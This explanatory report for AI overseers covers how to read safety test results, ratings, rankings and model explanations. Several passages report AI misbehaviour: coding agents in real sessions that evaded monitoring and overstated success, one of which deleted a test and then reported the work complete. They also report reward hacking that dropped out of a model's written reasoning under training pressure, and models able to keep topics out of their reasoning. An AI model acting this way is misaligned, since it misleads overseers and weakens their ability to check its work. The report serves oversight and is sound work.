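The rate of harm in use is the attack success rate multiplied by how often people attack. If 1 conversation in 100,000 were an attack of this kind, 100 million conversations would include 1,000 attacks and about 14 successes. Fourteen may be far too many for a harm this serious. The number could also rise quickly if someone published a method that works, even with no change in the model or its test score.

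Ordinary use isn't always safer than a test. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), researchers at the AI organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. They found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of sessions, and of agents overstating their success in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it could not convert, then reported the conversion as complete. The agents misbehaved without anyone attacking them. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own use, so other companies may see different rates.

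Test results can make a model look more dangerous than the version people use if its safeguards are off, or less dangerous if the counting method misses cases. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability, it turned off the safeguards that would normally block such work. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) states this in its abstract and adds that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public deployment. In separate work on cheating, AISI used an automated monitor that could miss cases, so it told readers to treat the reported rates as lower bounds.

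Warnings like these work best in the same sentence as the number, because people often copy a number without the paragraph around it. For the chemical weapons test, a developer could write, "When testers tried to get help with chemical weapons, about 14 in 1,000 attempts succeeded; this is not the share of ordinary conversations that lead to harm." For the cheating test, it could write, "The agent cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan wrote; we have not measured how often it cheats in customers' work."

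## Reading ratings, grades and rankings

An overseer given a failure rate has to decide whether it is acceptable. A rater makes part of that judgement in advance by turning the results into a colour, a level, a letter, a word such as "low" or a place in a ranking. This saves the overseer time, but it hides how much models with the same rating differ, and it can make nearly identical models look different. It also hides how much each result counted and why the rater chose that rating.

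### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with the likelihood of a harm along one side and its severity along the other. Each cell has a priority, such as low, medium or high. Organisations use these grids in fields as different as terrorism analysis and highway construction, but Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little research that rigorously tests whether they improve decisions.

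A small matrix shows the problem. Suppose an agency scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and splits each scale at 0.5. It calls a risk low if both scores are below 0.5, high if both are above, and medium otherwise. Multiplying the two scores gives the expected harm.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.24 | Low |
| B | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Medium |
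| C | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.48 | Medium |
| D | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 | High |

Risk B is about a tenth as large as A but is rated higher, and C is nearly twice as large as D but is rated lower. The medium category causes both errors because it covers expected harms from almost 0 to almost 0.5. Low and high are in the right order, since every low risk is below 0.25 and every high one is above it. Cox proved that a matrix ranks risks in the same order as the numbers only if its designer follows certain rules, as Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls the reversal "risk inversion" and retells Cox's example of two environmental hazards rated under a US military standard.

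Ratings are most likely to reverse the order of risks when common harms are mild and severe ones are rare, which is a plausible pattern for AI. Suppose that each harm's likelihood is 0.75 minus its severity. Harms with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 are then rated low, though their expected harm is between 0.125 and 0.141. All the others are rated medium, though their expected harm is below 0.125. An official who dealt with the medium risks first would deal with the smaller risks before the larger ones. Cox pointed out that picking at random would work better.

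A regulator might reasonably consider one catastrophe worse than many small harms with the same total. Multiplying likelihood by severity would then be the wrong way to compare risks, but the matrix does not provide a better one. An overseer can ask for the two estimates behind each cell and for the safeguards that keep them low. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk-management software, similarly advises companies to spend less time debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and more time mapping possible accidents and checking that the critical controls work.

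### Composite scores and their weights

A composite score is one number made by weighting and adding several results. Suppose model A scores 90 for coding and 60 for safety, while model B scores 70 and 78. With equal weights, A wins by 75 to 74. If coding counts for 40% and safety for 60%, B wins by 74.8 to 72. For any weight w on coding,

A's lead = 20w − 18(1 − w) = 38w − 18.

The lead disappears when w is 18/38, or about 47%, so moving less than three percentage points of weight from coding to safety is enough to change the winner. If A had scored higher on both tests, no choice of weights would put B ahead. An overseer who receives a composite score can ask which weights would reverse the order and whether a sensible person might choose them.

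*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. It tests whether AI models help or harm the people who use them, using 48,540 conversations between ten models and simulated users. An AI judge checked the conversations against 809 measures from 26 benchmarks. The researchers first counted every conversation equally, then recalculated the scores so that every benchmark counted equally. The table shows how often the four best models avoided harmful behaviour.

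| Model | Conversations count equally | Benchmarks count equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |

Luna and Sonnet swapped places although no model had behaved differently. Neither method is neutral. One list of harms from Stanford supplies 109 of the 349 measures of harm, so it makes up 31% of the score when conversations count equally. It makes up only 4% when benchmarks count equally, the same as a benchmark with one measure of harm. Terra ranks first under both methods, so an overseer can rely on its position more than on the order of the other three.

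### The letters on an AI label

ImpactBench also publishes an "AI Nutrition Label", which grades each model on one page. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* says the project presents its results so that parents, teachers and policymakers can read them directly. An example in the research paper puts two labels side by side:

| Category | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
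|---|---|---|
| Overall impact | B- (0.71) | C+ (0.69) |
| Avoids factual hallucination | A- | A- |
| Avoids sexual and intimate behaviour | B | A |
| Avoids sycophancy | B- | B |
| Avoids toxicity | B+ | C |
| Avoids harmful bias and discrimination | B- | B |
| Avoids unsafe advice | B | C+ |
| Avoids financial and legal harm | B- | C |
| Promotes agency | D- | D- |
| Promotes learning and skill development | F | D- |

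The overall scores differ by 0.02 but fall on either side of a grade boundary, so a busy reader may remember a B model and a C model. Sonnet has the better grade in four categories, Luna in three, and they tie in two. A school looking for a tutor would want to know that the B- model got an F for promoting learning. A bank might care more about Luna's lead on financial and legal harm.

MIT Media Lab states that ImpactBench imposes no single weighting and doesn't name a best model. The overall grade conflicts with this, because combining nine categories into one letter requires deciding how much each counts. The category grades are more useful, and readers can trace each one to the underlying conversations on the website. The website also includes a warning that the scores come from stress tests, not ordinary use.

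ImpactBench's website also uses colours, from red for low pass rates to green for high ones. Colour has the same drawback as an overall letter if it merges different results. On physical health, the models showed the desired behaviours in 72.9% of tests but avoided harmful ones, such as giving a medical diagnosis, in only 34.9%. An average of the two, about 54%, would get a mid-scale colour, which would not alert a hospital to the low score for avoiding harm.

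### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas.

| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
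| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The index uses the US grade scale, on which a C is worth 2.0, a C+ 2.3 and a B- 2.7. All nine grades fit the rule that a company gets the highest grade whose value its score reaches. By that rule, OpenAI's score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, so it got the same C as Google DeepMind, which scored 2.01. Anthropic's 2.66 was 0.04 short of a B-.

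OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so the scorecard shows a downward arrow beside its grade. A drop from 2.30 to 2.28 would have been enough to produce that arrow. A legislator shouldn't read it as a serious decline without comparing the two scores and checking whether the indicators changed.

Ranks distort the gaps between companies' scores even more. Third and fourth place are 0.69 points apart, while fifth and sixth are 0.01 apart. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gave the leaders' letter grades and reported that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. A reader can't tell from ranks alone how much of a company's move came from its own conduct and how much from its rivals'.

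Letter grades can also hide a lead that the raters consider important. The institute names OpenAI as the leader in risk assessment, but the scorecard gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ in that area. An overall grade can hide a weakness. Anthropic's overall C+ combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping very advanced AI under control.

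The reasons for a grade are hard to check. According to the Future of Life Institute, the experts chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential. The institute publishes only the average, and an average of 2.0 could come from seven Cs or from three As, a C and three Fs. A regulator should be much more cautious in the second case, because the experts would disagree sharply.

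Even a well-founded company grade is not a safety rating for the company's products. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) makes this point to business readers, noting that the scores combine technical risk assessment with governance and transparency. A company could improve its grade by publishing a better whistleblowing policy without making its current model any safer for a hospital to use.

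### When the test behind a ranking changes

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests run by the private firm Artificial Analysis. About a week later the firm replaced version 4 of the index with version 5, and Kimi fell to ninth. Pearl (2026) called the effect on Kimi's ranking "devastating" in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, an article for the technology site Gizmodo.

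Pearl gives two possible explanations for Kimi's fall. About 60% of the new index relies on private questions or withheld answers, which makes it harder for companies to train their models on the test. If Moonshot had trained Kimi on the old test, version 4 made Kimi look better than it was. But the physicist Stephen Hsu thought US models were ahead in mathematics and science, which Chinese labs had told him they did not prioritise. If so, Kimi's fall may partly reflect what the new index measures rather than inflated scores on the old one.

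Buyers would have reason to distrust Kimi's results on other public tests if its scores were inflated, but weakness in science might not matter to a company that wants help with customer emails. The change of rank can't show which explanation is right. Results on each component of both versions could help, especially on private and public questions in the same subject.

A day after the new index appeared, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and mentioned the model's first place on it in the second sentence of its blog post. The model came second to Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. A claim that a model "ranked first" therefore needs to include the index's name, version and date. Including the score also helps, because many models with adjacent ranks have scores too close to tell apart.

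### What readers take probability words to mean

Safety reports often describe risks in words such as "unlikely". The best-known attempt to standardise such words comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Its guidelines define "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%.

In 2009 the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por published an experiment in which volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probabilities meant by phrases such as "very likely". Readers took these phrases to be much less extreme than the IPCC defined them, and understood "very likely" as well below 90%. Letting them consult the definitions did not solve the problem, but printing the numerical range next to the phrase in each sentence brought their answers closer to the intended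 meaning. The readers were not officials, but regulators have no obvious protection against this misreading, and adding the range takes only a few characters.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an argument that depends heavily on words like "unlikely". The report claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is "very unlikely". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and the claim concerns misalignment that is undetected, severe and present across many situations. Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained the new models, and tests of their behaviour. Two of these claims make such misalignment "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely".

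Whether four weaker statements add up to "very unlikely" depends on numbers and on how much the evidence overlaps. Suppose "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 40%, and each figure is what one kind of evidence would justify for someone who started at 50%. If the four kinds of evidence were independent, their odds would multiply:

1/4 × 1/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 1/36, or a probability of about 3%.

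If all four claims depended on the same hidden assumption, such as that models behave normally when they know they are being tested, the answer could stay near 20%. To check this step, an overseer needs to know the percentages and which assumptions the claims share.

### "High" capability and "low" risk

OpenAI gives its models capability levels for several kinds of danger, including cyberattacks. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. One advantage of these levels over a bare score is that staff know what to do when a model reaches one.

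These ratings also lose information. A model just below High has the same status as a much weaker one, and a model rated Critical keeps that rating however much more capable it becomes, because Critical is the top level. The ratings also depend on someone's judgement about when a model "could" open up a new route to harm. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one.

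OpenAI's "High" rating describes what a model could do, whereas Anthropic's "low" describes the risk remaining, given the model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The same model could therefore receive both ratings. A legislator who sees "High" in one company's report and "low" in the other's can't conclude that the first company's model is more dangerous.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's reading of the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from automated AI research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because its best tests had become too easy for the models. A reader who compared only the ratings would have missed this drop in confidence.

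Evaluators at METR reviewed the misalignment claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed.

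The two reasons have very different consequences for the future. Suppose one company's model would succeed in 2% of attempts to cause serious harm if it had no safeguards, and the company's safeguards stop half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Another company's model would succeed in 50% of attempts without safeguards, but its safeguards stop 98% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

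| Reason for the low risk | Harmful attempts that succeed today | If the next model would always succeed without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | 1% | 50% |
| Strong safeguards | 1% | 2% |

Both companies could call today's risk "low", but only the second could expect it to stay fairly low, and only if its safeguards worked equally well against a stronger model. An overseer should therefore ask companies to state the main reason for a rating in the same sentence as the rating. A "low" rating that depends on a model's limited capability needs a new review before each more capable model comes into use, even if the last report is recent.

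Jurkovic and colleagues call METR's review relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

In November, METR had much more access for a separate review of the risk that models could speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Any summary of the review should include both findings, because an official who reads only "low risk" could miss the warning, and one who reads only about the threshold could think that disaster was close.

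### What food labels suggest

Ratings are useful because legislators can understand a letter grade in seconds and see that one company's is worse than another's, while few will read 186 pages or compare 37 indicators. People with influence already want to use such ratings. In MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?*, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Member of the European Parliament, praises the AI Nutrition Labels as a shared tool for regulators and citizens.

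Archiwaranguprok and colleagues justify their label partly by pointing to food nutrition labels, which have a much longer record. Nutri-Score, a label used in several European countries, grades food from a green A to a red E. In an international online experiment published in 2018, Manon Egnell and colleagues asked people to rank products by nutritional quality. Nutri-Score improved their rankings more than the other labels tested, including one that mainly gave numbers. The team included some of Nutri-Score's developers, so independent evidence is valuable.

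In 2021, Pierre Dubois and colleagues published a randomised trial of four nutrition labels in French supermarkets. The labels changed purchases far less than laboratory studies had suggested. Nutri-Score, the most effective of the four, increased purchases of the healthiest products but did not measurably reduce purchases of the least healthy ones. Simple grades can therefore help people compare products without changing their choices very much.

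The comparison with AI is imperfect. A shopper usually chooses between similar foods whose contents a laboratory can measure, but an overseer may be choosing a model for work it was never tested on. Some officials must also give reasons for their decisions, and a letter grade alone doesn't provide any.

Labels can also work by changing what producers do. A 2019 review by Siyi Shangguan and colleagues found that food manufacturers had reduced trans fats and salt in response to labelling. The Future of Life Institute similarly hopes its index will change what companies do by putting reputational pressure on them. This could work even if readers misunderstand the grades, provided that the easiest way to earn a better grade is to become safer. But a company 0.02 short of the next grade has a strong reason to look for the easiest way to gain 0.02, and the institute's website lists improvements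 that each company could make "with relatively modest effort".

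## Reading explanations of how a model reached its answer

A rating sums up how well a model performed, but some decisions depend on how it got its results. One hospital model might recognise pneumonia from the lungs in an X-ray, and another from a label that a busy clinic prints in the corner. Both could earn the same rating until the clinic changes its labels. The law can also require explanations. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) notes that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made by algorithms.

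Developers offer displays that explain how a model reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what happened inside the model, and plausible if it makes sense to a reader. An overseer can see whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. For example, if a lender's model rejected someone because of their postcode, a chart that gave low income as the main reason would still seem plausible. To test faithfulness, researchers change the model or its input and check whether the explanation changes as it should.

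### Heatmaps

A heatmap is meant to colour the parts of an image or text that mattered most to a model's answer. The simplest method calculates how much the answer's score would change if each pixel changed slightly:

importance of pixel i = ∂S / ∂xᵢ

Here S is the score and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. In a toy model with two pixels and S = 3x₁ + x₂, the first pixel gets an importance of 3 and the second gets 1. If the model's weights (3 and 1) change, the map changes too. Similar methods work on text. *Grounded but Misleading* (An, Ng and colleagues, 2026) uses one to pick out the ten words or symbols that most influenced a scam detector.

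Even a heatmap that accurately shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output doesn't show which features in those parts mattered. A bright patch near the edge of an X-ray could mean that the model responded to a shadow on the lung or to the clinic's label beside it.

Some heatmaps fail a more basic test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image models with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. Randomising every layer removes everything the model learned about birds, so a heatmap explaining the answer "bird" should then look very different from the original. Heatmaps from the plain gradient above and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same, however many layers the researchers randomised.

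In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained models on images with shuffled labels, so each model had to memorise meaningless answers. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model, and its pictures were very similar to some of the heatmaps. Such maps may have seemed convincing because the outline of a bird looks like a good reason for answering "bird".

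Other methods' failures were even harder to see. Two of them multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value or something close to it, so a black background gets no importance whatever the model does, and the object's shape shows up in the map. Viewers could still make out the bird after several of the model's layers had been randomised. The pattern of positive and negative values, which separates evidence for the answer from evidence against it, no longer resembled the original, but nobody could detect this from a single map.

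*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), a reply to this work, found that the results depend on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when the test used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Its maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random model. One likely reason for the earlier failure is that a picture of a single object gives even a random model little else to respond to.

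So a heatmap method that failed in 2018 may still be useful for some purposes, and one that passed may fail on a hospital's own scans. Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that a new model's heatmaps changed a great deal when its weights were randomised, which suggests that they reflect what the model learned. An overseer can ask a developer to run the same test on images from the intended use.

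### Charts of feature importance

Banks, insurers and public agencies often use models that work on tables of facts about people. Each column, such as age or income, is called a feature, and an importance chart shows one bar for each feature. The popular method SHAP calculates the bars from Shapley values, which economists devised to divide a team's proceeds fairly among its members.

Suppose a lender's model predicts a 20% risk of default for an average applicant and 60% for one applicant in particular. Given only that person's income, the model would predict 30%, and given only their debts, 40%. The share of the increase attributed to each feature depends on which one comes first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders.

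| Order | Added by income | Added by debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 points | 30 points |
| Debts first | 20 points | 20 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 15 points | 25 points |

The two values add up to 40 points, the whole gap between 20% and 60%. LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a straight-line formula to the results and uses the slopes as importance scores.

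These scores describe only the model, so they can't show that paying off debts would make someone a safer borrower. They can also make an influential fact look unimportant. If a lender's table includes both postcode and neighbourhood, the score for location may be split between the two columns, and each may then rank low on the chart.

Different methods can also disagree about the same model. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) applied three explanation methods to one model trained and tested on 1,000 German credit records. All three showed that being very young raised an applicant's predicted risk. For several groups of middle-aged and older applicants, LIME and one version of SHAP showed that age lowered the risk, while a second version of SHAP showed almost no effect. A regulator checking for age discrimination could therefore reach a different conclusion depending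 on which explanation software the lender used. The paper also cites earlier work showing that a model can be built to produce misleading SHAP and LIME charts, so a chart that shows no discrimination is weak evidence when it comes from a company under investigation.

Even specialists struggle to read these charts. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, along with charts explaining it. The researchers had tampered with the data, for example by changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. This put an obvious spike at 38 in the charts, but only four people questioned it. One participant wasn't sure why 38 mattered so much but decided that it made sense because the chart clearly showed it. On average, participants noticed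 2.5 of six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it no less ready for use. About two thirds of all participants considered the model ready. At most 5.6% could accurately describe what a chart's score axis represented, and about half didn't understand it at all.

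More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use, which gives regulators some reason to have a specialist check importance charts. In contrast, Cleveland and McGill found that technical staff were no better than others at judging the length of a bar. The survey had no group without charts, so it can't show whether the charts made people's decisions worse. It does show that people may not become suspicious even when an importance chart is nonsense.

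### Showing the whole formula

Some models are simple enough for a developer to publish the complete formula, which avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing the formula helps people use a model well. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone in the main groups saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some also saw the formula, which used two or eight features, while others saw only the prediction.

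People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. Their own estimates would have been more accurate if they had followed the predictions more closely.

The last two apartments in the first experiment were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model greatly overpriced it because the formula added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed its cause. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices. On the other unusual apartment, which had two bathrooms, people who had a model made worse estimates than people who had none. This fits automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's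 advice without checking it enough.

The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they added a note to some screens pointing out the unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People also corrected the model better in the third experiment, where they estimated every price themselves before they saw the model at all. An agency could likewise flag unusual cases and have caseworkers record their own view first.

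A regulator who wants to know whether a lender's model uses nationality can find out from the formula, but not from a list of predictions, so these results don't justify accepting secret formulas. They show that the formula was worse for a different purpose, prompting ordinary users to notice a bad answer.

### Pages of examples for an internal feature

A large language model has no formula that a person could read, so researchers try to find out what its internal parts respond to. Each neuron in the model produces a number, called its activation, for the text it receives. Researchers run a large collection of sentences through the model, sort them by one neuron's activation and print the top few as a page of examples. If these sentences share a theme, the neuron seems to detect that theme. Researchers make similar pages for patterns of activity across many neurons, called features. A company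 might use such a page as evidence that it has found its model's "deception feature".

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that these pages can suggest a false meaning. In one collection of text, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 of BERT, an early Google language model, strongly suggested that the neuron detected song titles. In a set of 58,645 sentences from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey of this research, reports that neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

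Differences between the datasets were part of the cause. Sentences from the same dataset tended to cluster together inside the model, so strongly that a simple program could identify a sentence's dataset from the model's activity. The top sentences may therefore share a theme partly because of which dataset the researchers searched.

A page of ten examples would also leave out more than 99.9% of the Wikipedia sentences. Suppose the ten sentences that most activate a supposed deception feature are all lies, but thousands of polite refusals activate it half as strongly. A monitor that raised an alarm at half strength would produce mostly false alarms, and readers couldn't tell this from the page unless it included examples from the middle of the range.

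The same illusion could affect any page that shows only the top examples from one dataset, although BERT is tiny by current standards and newer methods may find features with clearer meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. A page of examples also shows only what activates a feature, not what the feature does. To show that a deception feature matters to the model's answers, a developer would have to suppress it and measure whether the model deceives people less often.

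### The model's own written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Legislators and board members can read this text without special training, which makes it the most inviting explanation display for them. But it can be a mistake to read it like a person's account of their own thoughts, because the model's answer may not depend on the sentences that seem most important.

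Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences a later sentence in a model's reasoning depends on. They took reasoning that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, wrote while solving school mathematics problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model generate a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the deleted one. They removed randomness from the models' choice of words, so only the deletion could cause a change.

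Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each question, they had to choose which of four marked sentences in a model's reasoning would change a later sentence if it were deleted. They chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People with a background in science or technology did no better, nor did people who had read such reasoning before. Spending longer on a question didn't help either.

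Readers were often wrong even when they agreed. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions.) So a panel that agrees on why a model did something may still be wrong.

One of the questions suggests why people did so badly. A runner does three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the model's reasoning includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer for which earlier sentence this depended on was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began the next step differently. A reader would naturally think the answer was an earlier sentence that gave the same distance, but deleting that sentence made no difference, presumably because the problem itself still gave the distance.

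The test therefore measured whether people could predict which sentence would alter the next one, which is narrower than whether they understand the reasoning. A participant could follow the arithmetic and still fail. Someone who chose the logical source of a fact could even score below chance, which may be why participants got only 20.9% right with Qwen3, compared with 37.8% with DeepSeek-R1. The study doesn't show that people would miss a plan to cheat that a model had written out, but it is good evidence against claims such as "the model refused the loan because of this sentence" when nobody has tried removing the sentence.

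An explanation can also mislead while citing the right evidence. An and colleagues used a detector to find the words that made a message look like a scam, then had GPT-5.2 write explanations for the message's recipient. Some explanations treated the words as warning signs, while others mentioned the same words but played down the danger, for example by calling a suspicious request "routine account verification". Human raters gave the second kind an average of 3.66 for how well it seemed to rest on evidence, but only 3.00 for helpfulness and 3.14 for how well it supported its reasoning. The raters seem to have noticed a problem, but a reviewer who checked only whether an explanation cited evidence could have approved it. The test covered just 18 messages, and the researchers deliberately asked for the misleading versions, so it doesn't show how often models write such explanations without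 being asked.

### When training changes what the model writes

A model's written reasoning can become less informative when developers train the model to make that reasoning look better. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning and involved reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a set of forum posts, reproduces the results.

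| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The second measure shows the model becoming less honest, but an overseer who saw only a chart of the first would have concluded the opposite. If the second measure tracks the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks left out of the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks mentioned in it would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% therefore describes how often certain words appeared, not how many hacks the model openly discussed.

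In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which makes it more likely that the pressure caused the drop.

Before the pressure took effect, the model's reasoning mentioned almost nine out of ten hacks. This is a strong reason to keep written reasoning available to overseers, even though they may misjudge which sentences matter. A mention of cheating is a reason to investigate, but its absence is much weaker evidence that the model was honest, especially if a developer has trained the model based on how its reasoning looks.

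Models also differ in how well they can control their reasoning when a tester tells them what it should or shouldn't contain. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, and that nobody knew it at the time of release because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet. An overseer needs to know whether a model can keep a topic out of its reasoning before treating the topic's absence as reassuring, even though a model that can do this may not do it unprompted.

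### Do pictures persuade by themselves?

Some people worry that a scientific-looking picture makes any claim more convincing, an idea that owes much to a 2008 study by the psychologists David McCabe and Alan Castel. Participants read short articles about brain research and rated the scientific reasoning more highly when the text came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no picture. If heatmaps worked the same way, a company could win over a committee with a colourful picture that showed nothing useful.

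Later experiments with far more participants did not support the finding. In 2013 Robert Michael and colleagues reported that when they combined a series of replications with the original data, the brain image had little or no influence. Neither team tested officials, but the larger body of evidence gives little reason to think that the mere presence of a picture persuades people.

A fluent paragraph of technical language may deserve more suspicion than a picture. Deena Weisberg and colleagues found in 2008 that irrelevant sentences about neuroscience made bad explanations of human behaviour more satisfying to non-experts. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found a similar effect in 2015, and adding brain images to the text did not increase it.

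Heatmaps can still mislead people despite the failed replications, because the brain images only decorated an argument that people could read for themselves, whereas a heatmap is itself the argument. Someone who trusts a heatmap from a method that ignores the model's weights has drawn a reasonable conclusion from false evidence. Kaur and colleagues' survey also suggests that readers respond to a picture's content, since nonsense charts lowered their confidence in the model. However, they didn't rate the model as less ready for use.

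### When explanations do help

Explanations seem most useful when they let readers check an answer for themselves. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this with 98 English speakers and a model that identified handwritten numerals in Kannada, a script used in southern India. The participants couldn't read Kannada. For each of 36 numerals, they saw the model's answer beside three examples from its training data and judged whether the answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong.

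One group saw the examples that were most similar to the numeral by the model's own measure. The other group saw examples typical of the model's answer. If the model mistook a 6 for a 5, typical 5s would look clearly different from the 6, but the closest matches might be untidy 5s that looked like a 6. On a five-point scale of correctness, people who saw typical examples rated the wrong answers 2.49 on average, compared with 2.83 in the other group. Both groups rated the right answers about 4.3. The typical examples also led to faster and more accurate decisions.

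This is encouraging because the better examples helped participants with no expertise reject wrong answers without making them doubt right ones. But both groups saw examples, so the study can't show how much either kind helps compared with none. People may also be less alert in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of a model's answers should be wrong. Few questions regulators face are as easy to check by eye as the shape of a numeral.

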